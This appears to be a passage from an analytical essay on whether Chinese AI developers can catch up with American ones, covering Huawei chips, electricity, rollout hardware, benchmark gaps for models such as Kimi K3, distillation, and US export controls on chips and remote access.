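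Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current large system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 in late 2026. In a system that large, data moving between distant chips passes through several shared links, so performance depends on the software keeping most traffic between nearby chips.

Software is another weakness. Nvidia's CUDA, the programs and tools that developers use to run AI on its chips, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers have reported frequent crashes and poor documentation, and Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code. Even with Huawei engineers present, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's.

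This problem looks more temporary than the others, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips also find the faults and help fix them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a later claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, CANN or its competitors can now support very large runs, though not necessarily efficiently.

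### Electricity

A country with enough chips also needs electricity to run them. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. The 1.9 gigawatts works out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

Huawei's chips need more power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the company's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice OpenAI's figure.

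China can tolerate this inefficiency because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has few chips to power. Huawei's entire 2026 output of chips would need less than 2 gigawatts. Nvidia's would need about 25 gigawatts at OpenAI's ratio, or somewhat less because newer chips are more efficient. Most of Nvidia's chips will go to American data centres. Electricity is therefore likely to hold back American developers first. It would seriously limit China only if the country obtained many times more chips than it has now.

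### Chips that suit rollouts

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but memory bandwidth often limits rollouts. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, built a case for tighter export controls on this difference.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its limits on chips' arithmetic speed in October 2023. The H20 does only about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes versus 80) and reads it faster (4.0 trillion bytes a second versus 3.4 trillion). Somala reported that the H20 generated up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100 when serving few users at once. Somala argued that a rule aimed at chips used for training left out much of what now improves AI, because reasoning models, agents and synthetic data all depend on generating text.

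Chinese companies had already bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when the United States began to require licences for the chip. Washington lifted the restriction that July, but Beijing then restricted imports. The 1.5 million H20s equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but almost 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. Counting H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed may therefore greatly understate China's capacity for rollouts.

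How much it understates that capacity depends on how many rollouts a chip handles at once. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes up two bytes and each rollout uses it in about two operations, so the chip does about one operation per rollout for every byte of parameters it reads. In the time it takes to read a byte, an H20 can do about 37 operations and an H100 about 295. The H20 therefore reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 short rollouts at once, and the H100 at nearly 300. In large batches of short answers, the H100 is several times faster.

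Long rollouts, such as those coding agents produce, favour the H20 again. Each rollout has its own record of the text so far, so running more rollouts together does not reduce the amount of data the chip must read for each one. However, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks these records by more than 90%, which makes arithmetic speed matter more again for short and medium-length texts.

Somala also argued that China's efficiency could outweigh its shortage of hardware. With a fifteenth of the chips but 30 times the efficiency, China could generate twice as much text as the United States. This is the weakest part of the argument. The efficiency figure comes from comparing the running costs of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them too.

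Huawei's chips also look better for rollouts than for training. The high-bandwidth version of the Ascend 950 does half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 but reads memory somewhat faster. At an assumed price of $20,000, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but less than a third as much arithmetic. ByteDance and Tencent said in 2025 that they planned to serve users with Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

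But half of Huawei's production in 2026 is the version with slower memory, which reads 1.6 trillion bytes a second, less than half as many as an H20. Huawei designed it for reading prompts, when a chip can process many tokens at once, rather than for writing answers. The HBM shortage thus hurts Chinese developers most in writing answers, where their other chips do relatively well. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, which is about three times its share of arithmetic capacity but still very small.

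### Rollouts at distant sites

Rollouts can also run far from the main cluster, because the chips running them mostly send back text, and 100,000 tokens take up less than a megabyte. In ordinary pretraining, chips have to combine their results after every batch, so slow links leave all of them waiting.

Prime Intellect, an American startup, tested this approach with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model released in May 2025. Contributors around the world generated the rollouts on their own chips, and software checked that they had used the right model. Starting from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, RL raised the score on the 2024 AIME competition only from 76.6% to 78.8%. The run showed that the method worked, but it did not show that it was a good way to make a better model. QwQ had already had extensive RL, so there may have been little left to gain.

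INTELLECT-3, released that November, had 106 billion parameters and scored 90.8% on the same competition. Prime Intellect started from an open-weight model by Zhipu and trained it on 512 H200 chips for about two months. Those chips were in a single cluster, so the better score is not evidence for distributed training. The company evidently still found a single site more practical when one was available.

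Cursor's Composer 2 is better evidence that distant sites can do serious work, because its rollouts ran on two continents. However, Cursor ran those sites itself rather than relying on strangers' chips.

Distributed rollouts suit China's situation. Many Chinese companies bought chips during a rush to build language models in 2023 and later gave up on building them. According to an Alibaba Cloud researcher whom Somala cites, many of the "10,000-GPU clusters" that companies advertise are separate groups of chips in different places. Developers could use such groups for rollouts, along with rented data centres in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented foreign chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But that delay hardly affects rollouts, and a company can also run a whole training job inside one foreign data centre.

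Spreading chips across several buildings does not reduce the number a developer needs. Mechanize estimates that RL on 100,000 tasks would take $240 million of compute. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that is 96 million chip-hours, or about 11,000 H100s running for a year. Spreading them out usually raises the total, because some chips sit idle until new parameters arrive and others produce rollouts from an outdated version of the model.

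The advantage also applies only to rollouts. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team used about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. For other models, the split ranges from mostly pretraining for K2-Horizon to roughly even for Grok 4. Moving every rollout to scattered chips would free very little of a developer's main cluster at Qwen's ratio, but a great deal at Grok 4's. Even then, the developer would need a large cluster to pretrain its own model, or someone else's open-weight model to start from.

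## What the record of Chinese models shows

Chinese developers provide the closest thing to a real-world test of which inputs matter, because they have had huge numbers of users and plenty of engineers but much less compute than their American rivals. Their models should be leading by now if users or engineers were the binding constraint, and far behind and losing ground if only compute mattered. Neither has happened since January 2025. On most broad measures, the best Chinese models have trailed by four to eight months at release, though the size of the gap depends a good deal on the measure.

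### Measuring the gap

A capability gap is usually measured backward, as the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader reached some level in January and the follower reaches it in July. The backward-looking gap is six months. If the follower then takes nine more months to reach the leader's July level, the forward-looking gap is nine months. The forward-looking gap is harder to estimate because it depends on how much compute and talent the follower will have.

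The backward-looking gap also grows by a day for every day that the follower releases nothing. If a developer's models are *g* months behind at release and come out *T* months apart, its gap ranges from *g* to *g* + *T* months and averages *g* + *T*/2. A developer that is five months behind at each release and releases every six months is eight months behind on average. Launch-day comparisons always measure the follower's gap at its smallest. A country's gap varies less, because another of its labs may release something better in the meantime.

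To measure a model's level, analysts have to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, borrows a method from school exams. It gives each model *i* a capability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and adjusts them until

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*δ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ))

fits the results as well as possible. It then converts capability to a points scale, on which 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, works similarly but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

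### From R1 to GLM-5.2

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. Looking back on the excitement that followed, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *On Kimi K3* that DeepSeek was about eight months behind overall, though it had matched some important features sooner. Its free app showed users the model's reasoning, which American apps then hid, and many people mistook the cost of one training run for the company's whole budget. RL also still took little compute, so a shortage of chips mattered less than it would later.

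Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI (2025) rated it the best Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, K2 Thinking solved 56.2% of tasks and V3.1 54.8%, while Anthropic's Opus 4, which was over five months old, solved 66.7%. On problems from a Stanford maths tournament, however, K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8%, so the maths results alone would not have shown a gap with US models.

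DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, produced the clearest disagreement between a developer's figures and an outside test. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The scores show where the difference comes from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
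|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford maths tournament (public) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (mostly secret) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, converting programs between languages (secret) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

On CAISI's combined scale, V4 had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. This means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's, so it would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

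Public benchmarks make a follower look better for several reasons. The questions may have leaked into its training data. A developer can also train on tasks very similar to the benchmark without having seen the questions, and then choose which scores to publish. On the maths tests in the table, every good model now scores close to 100%, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher.

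CAISI is part of the American government, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA. Some of its findings also favoured DeepSeek. In 2025 CAISI had judged DeepSeek's models to be behind on both cost and performance, but it found that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

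Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and fits the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of about six months. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond (91.4% to 90.9%) but much lower on PortBench (41.7% to 60.7%).

### Kimi K3

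Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Fable 5 had 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59, while GLM-5.2 had 51 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44. The top three models now came from three different labs and were only three points apart. (On a later version of the index, in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, K3 has 44 and Sol has 47. The company had changed the tests, so K3 had not become worse.)

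Some observers concluded that China had drawn level with the United States in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", relying largely on rankings by the evaluator Arena, where K3 came first in front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks".

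The Artificial Analysis scores do support a gap measured in weeks. Opus 4.8, which scored 56, came out 49 days before K3, and Fable 5, which scored 60, came out 37 days before it. The American frontier therefore passed 57 points five to seven weeks before K3's launch.

K3 had nearly caught up with the models American companies sold, but that calculation leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and never offered for general use. Mowshowitz judges K3 to be solidly behind Mythos Preview, and K3 came out 100 days after that announcement, so the American lead was at least three months. Anthropic's employees had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, which would add another six weeks.

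K3's standing also depends on the choice of tests. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks included 12 on vision but no demanding test of pure mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, early results put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. A preliminary ECI calculation by scaling01 gave K3 155.5 points, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, compared with 160 for Fable 5.

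| Estimate of K3's gap at release | Months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | 3–5 |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 |
| Mowshowitz | at least 4, most likely about 6 |

Chinese models can come close to the best American ones even on private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a set of long office tasks that the company keeps private, with 1,543 points to Fable 5's 1,574. If these scores use the standard Elo scale, Fable 5 would win only about 54% of direct comparisons. Leaked questions cannot explain K3's result, because the tasks are private. K3 seems to have been within weeks of the best public models at office work and front-end coding, but much further behind in hard mathematics.

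The most believable overall estimate of Chinese models' lag is four to six months. That is shorter than the eight months CAISI measured for V4, but Mowshowitz adds that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more in each one. A gap can therefore shrink in months while the difference in ability stays the same. On scaling01's trend lines, five months of progress is about 6 ECI points at OpenAI's pace and 10 at Anthropic's.

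### What could explain K3

Simple arithmetic suggests how much there is to explain. If the leaders' training compute grows *g*-fold a year, a developer with 1/*k* of that compute should trail by

log *k* ÷ log *g* years.

Epoch AI put the growth at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind. Better algorithms shorten the lag if everybody can use them. If they triple what each unit of compute achieves every year, *g* rises to 12 and the lag falls to 11 months. Both the threefold rate and the one-tenth share are assumptions. Moonshot's compute is not public, but Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. To be only four to six months behind with a tenth of the compute, Moonshot would have needed to get roughly three to six times as much out of each unit as the leader did.

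Size is probably part of the explanation. K3 has almost three times as many parameters as Moonshot's previous models, and Mowshowitz doubts that it is much better than expected for a Kimi model that large. Moonshot cannot easily repeat that increase soon. A bigger model also takes more compute to train, other things being equal, so gains from size still depend on chips.

The main alternative explanation is better algorithms. In an ordinary language model, each layer adds its output to a running total passed to the next layer. K3 uses a design called attention residuals, in which later layers can choose how much weight to give the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. In experiments that Moonshot published earlier in 2026, a model with this design matched an ordinary one while using 20% less training compute, which makes it 1.25 times as efficient. Moonshot estimates that K3's training is about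 2.5 times as efficient as K2's overall, including other changes to the architecture, data and training methods. If the gains multiply, those other changes together doubled efficiency.

This is impressive for a company of about 300 people, if the figure is right. But Moonshot compares K3 with its own earlier model. American developers also improved their methods over the same period and can read Moonshot's papers, so better algorithms narrow the gap only to the extent that Moonshot finds them faster or keeps them to itself.

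Distillation surely contributed as well. Mowshowitz calls it clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind says distillation alone could not explain K3's results. K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, which supports Lambert's view that Fable 5 came out too late to contribute much. The timing of China's progress provides some indirect evidence of distillation. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Moonshot and Z.ai had improved faster than the American labs since some point between August and October 2025, but the ECI shows no such catch-up. One would expect this difference if the labs had copied answers on popular kinds of task, but also if they had trained hard for well-known tests. The analysis also singled out the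 two fastest-improving Chinese labs, which exaggerates the trend.

The case for bought environments is weaker, because no public evidence connects a particular purchase to K3. SemiAnalysis' claim about Surge's environments concerned K2 Thinking, which CAISI found only slightly better than DeepSeek's model from a few months earlier. K3's gains do look like the result of training in good office environments. It scored 1,668 Elo on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, up from 1,190 for K2.6, and came first on Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench with 53%. But distillation or Moonshot's own environments could have produced the same gains.

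There is more direct evidence for the use of rented chips. The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). This casts doubt on the view that Chinese companies cannot use rented foreign chips for large-scale training. Fortune reports that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, enough to rent 91,000 H100s for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour if it spent the money on nothing else. Renting changes *k*. With a quarter of the leader's compute instead of a tenth, the second calculation above gives a lag of about seven months, which leaves little for the other explanations to account for.

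### "Too compute poor"

A week before K3 appeared, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". After the launch, Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, cited that sentence as an example of a mistaken Western consensus. Somaia argues that scarcity forced Moonshot to invent, citing Mooncake, software the company built because it did not have enough GPUs. Somaia thinks a small lab with good judgement can build a frontier model with much less compute, though it may lack the chips to offer that model to many customers.

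Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, largely accepted the point about talent. He credited a small, extremely gifted team whose research on RL, architecture and data made up for much of its compute deficit. But he pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs abroad.

The original sentence was still literally true after K3, which ranked third among public models and well behind Mythos Preview. But it was misleading, because a reader would hardly have expected a Chinese model to be within three points of the top of the index a week later. Somaia's reply is also weak, because K3 would show that talent can replace compute only if Moonshot had been confined to the chips available inside China, and according to later reports it was not. Both sides agree that Moonshot was short of compute for serving customers. It had to stop taking new subscribers within days of the launch.

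### The squeeze in autumn 2026

In November 2026 Chinese developers came under pressure on two inputs at once. American companies had made their models harder to distil, and on 19 November a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described a simultaneous clampdown by the US government and American AI companies. Reuters published the most detailed account on 26 November, which appears in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Some of it described events and some of it predictions:

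| Report | Status in late November |
|---|---|
| Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 | Had happened, according to two people |
| Safeguards against distillation caused part of that delay | One person's explanation |
| The same safeguards slowed Moonshot's work | One person's account |
| The new rule pushes GLM-5.5 into early 2027 or later | Forecast by one person |
| Moonshot's release interval grows from six months to a year or more | Forecast, if it loses all overseas compute |

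The headline figure, a doubling of Moonshot's interval that would put Kimi K4 in about mid-2027, is therefore the least certain part. Moonshot still had some overseas compute and was looking for ways to avoid losing it. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company was trying harder to rent capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. It had also reportedly started using Google and Meta models as teachers when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. When a developer can switch teachers like this, safeguards at two companies cause delay and expense but do not stop it from distilling other companies' models.

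If the forecast came true, the average gap for a developer that is five months behind at each release would grow from eight months to 11, because each model would go longer before being replaced. This assumes K4 would still be only five months behind at release, which seems optimistic after a year with less compute.

There is firmer evidence that GLM-5.5 missed its date, but the cause is still uncertain. The new rule was in force for only the last 12 days of November, so it can hardly be the main reason unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away before it took effect. GLM-5.5 is also much larger than its predecessor, with about 3 trillion parameters compared with roughly 750 billion, and projects of that size can run late for ordinary reasons. Google had more chips than almost anyone and still delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro for months, reportedly because the model was missing its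 performance targets. Z.ai had also begun using its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, and DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips shows that such a change can cause long delays.

Nobody outside the companies can check the anonymous accounts, and the people who gave them may have reasons to favour one explanation. Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong and Moonshot told investors in July that it planned to follow, so both would rather blame Washington and Anthropic for a late model than their own engineers. Meanwhile, on 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models with two trillion to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, better algorithms will have made up for part of the delay.

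In July, before the squeeze, scaling01 projected from Moonshot's own trend that it would match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from 7 November to 22 February 2027. The trend for Chinese models as a group reached that level in March 2027, a projected gap of 11 months. If Moonshot has nothing better than K3 until mid-2027, it will miss even the late end of its range by about four months.

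Comparing Moonshot and Z.ai could then help separate the causes. Both face the same safeguards against distillation, but Moonshot depends more on chips abroad. If Moonshot slows much more than Z.ai, lost compute is the more likely reason. If they slow equally, the safeguards become a better explanation, although Z.ai's move to Chinese chips could produce the same result.

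## What this means for export controls

An export control works best on an input that a rival is short of and cannot quickly get elsewhere. Governments have controlled or discussed controlling five of the inputs to a frontier model. The table applies the four tests for a national asset to each, from the point of view of the US government and the Chinese developers it wants to slow.

| Input | Binding constraint? | Concentrated in the US? | Hard to replace? | Can Washington withhold it? |
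|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, for years | Mostly, apart from smuggling |
| Remote use of chips | Yes, for companies that rent abroad | Yes, since the chips are American designs | Partly | Probably, but the rule is new |
| Outputs of models on public sale | In fields new to a developer | Yes, for the strongest models | No | Hardly |
| Expert-built training data | Sometimes | Yes, in experience of making it | For a year or two, perhaps | New orders, but not finished files |
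| User data | Rarely | No | Seldom needs replacing | Partly |

### Chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later and restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The outgoing Biden administration then published a worldwide licensing scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also covered the parameters of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the scheme and has now repealed it. In 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, then lifted the restriction three months later. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the much stronger H200.

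The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. The exporter must certify that American buyers will not have to wait longer for chips as a result, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. Chinese companies that want the chips for sites outside China still face a presumption of denial.

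Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing has been limiting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Their combined arithmetic speed is about two thirds that of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

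Beijing restricts chip imports even though chips may be China's binding constraint. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. The most likely explanation is that the government wants a chip industry that no foreign official can cut off, while companies like ByteDance want to train models this year. The companies have been buying smuggled chips and renting others abroad, which is better evidence of a shortage than what the government permits.

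The US government's commitment to export controls has also varied, and how strict a licence requirement is depends on the officials who decide on the licences. Three people told The Information that the official who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which grants export licences, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

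### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover selling computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad.

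*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November, regulates the chips rather than the rental of computing power. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will judge each application case by case.

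A data centre that later takes on such customers needs a licence at that point. One that served them before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat works because the operators of nearly all large data centres will want to buy newer chips.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. A chip's score is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

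1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Nvidia's newer B200 does about 4,500 trillion such operations a second, so the same calculation gives it a score of 36,000 and a limit of 333 chips. The last column of the table shows the total speed at which the permitted chips can read their memory, in thousands of trillions of bytes per second.

| Chip | Score | Chips at the threshold | Combined memory bandwidth |
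|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 2.5 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 3.6 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2.7 |

The score measures only arithmetic, so a customer who rents H200s instead of H100s gets over 40% more memory bandwidth under the same limit. Memory bandwidth often limits long rollouts, which makes the H200 the better choice for reinforcement learning. The January rule on direct sales limits both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, but the November threshold leaves out memory bandwidth and so restricts rollouts less than it appears to.

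The threshold is still low for frontier work. With 760 H100s, a developer could repeat the 100,000 GPU-hours of RL behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero in under six days. But by Mechanize's estimate of the compute needed, RL on 100,000 tasks would take the same chips more than 14 years. Chinese companies would need about 1,300 data centres, each just under the threshold, to replace the roughly one million H100-equivalents they were renting.

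A developer that only wanted rollouts would need far fewer sites. Fifteen such sites could finish Mechanize's 100,000 tasks in a year. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether this definition covers 15 rented sites that download new parameters after each training step and send back text. This would be worth clarifying because reinforcement learning is the kind of training that is easiest to divide between sites. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

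The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the transactions. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing. Malaysia has reason to take this seriously because its data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021. Its trade minister said on 18 November that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

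Enforcement began within days. Washington blacklisted entities in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government was preparing to warn its data centres about them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre. Such arrangements are the main weakness of a rule that depends on what the seller knows. A chipmaker sells to a server company, which sells to a data centre, which rents to a local firm with a Chinese customer. Each may truthfully say that it dealt with a Malaysian company, unless the law requires it to ask further. The new rule requires sellers and data centres to check who ultimately owns their customers.

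The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce, according to the bureau's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. BIS, whose head reportedly hurried H200 licences through, will now decide, application by application, how much computing power Chinese companies may rent. It is too early to tell how strict BIS will be, or how much the rule had to do with the delays that Z.ai and Moonshot reportedly face.

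### The exception for recommendation systems

The November rule does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the programs that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS excluded them because these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese company may therefore still rent thousands of American chips to train a recommender system on the clicks of hundreds of millions of users, but not to train a language model.

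The American rule's exemption for recommendation systems would have surprised Kai-Fu Lee's readers in 2018, who counted these systems among China's greatest strengths. The American government would probably not have exempted them if it still held that view. The exemption implies that the officials who wrote the rule consider learning from clicks much less important than training general models, which fits the evidence that large audiences do not produce frontier models.

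The implication is not certain, because the exception depends on what a system does, not on the data it uses. The exception may also have been meant to spare data centres that serve large shopping and video apps. And the Justice Department does treat user data as dangerous. One of its programmes bars brokers from selling Americans' location or genetic records to China in bulk. The main worry is that China could use the records against the people they describe, although the executive order behind the programme also mentions that such data can help to build AI.

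The exception could also weaken the rule. The chips that train a recommendation system can also train a language model, and the data centre may not be able to tell from outside which one its customer is running. Even if ByteDance used rented chips abroad only to train its recommendation systems, moving that work would free chips in China for its language models.

The user data that language-model developers want most is for sale inside China. According to Huxiu, a record of how someone used an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $450. The founder of one profitable app company asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading, and the friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data. Because Chinese developers can buy this data domestically, an American ban on exporting user data would not deprive them of much.

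### Model outputs

Kimi K3 turned distillation into a political issue in Washington. Its release squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle, as Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, put it. Most of the official response so far has consisted of warnings and proposals:

- In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.
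- A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, is before Congress. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports it and also wants the Commerce Department to put the accused companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them.
- In October members of both parties proposed a milder bill. It would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write guidance on distillation attacks and would bring companies together on cyber defence, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.
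- In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China finished a seven-month investigation. They recommended that companies and the government share information about threats and that Washington "impose costs on illicit extraction".

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it.

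Adding a company to the Entity List would probably do little on its own to stop distillation. Zhipu was already on the list when, by Anthropic's count, it made more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days. The list restricts exports, and as Wiley's lawyers point out, BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it has not received an export. A listing can still punish a company by making chips harder to get, but the added punishment may be small for a developer already under chip controls.

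In June 2026 the US government placed export controls directly on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). It has since resumed selling Fable. Such controls are hard to target, because a company that cannot be sure who its customers are may have to cut off all of them to block a few.

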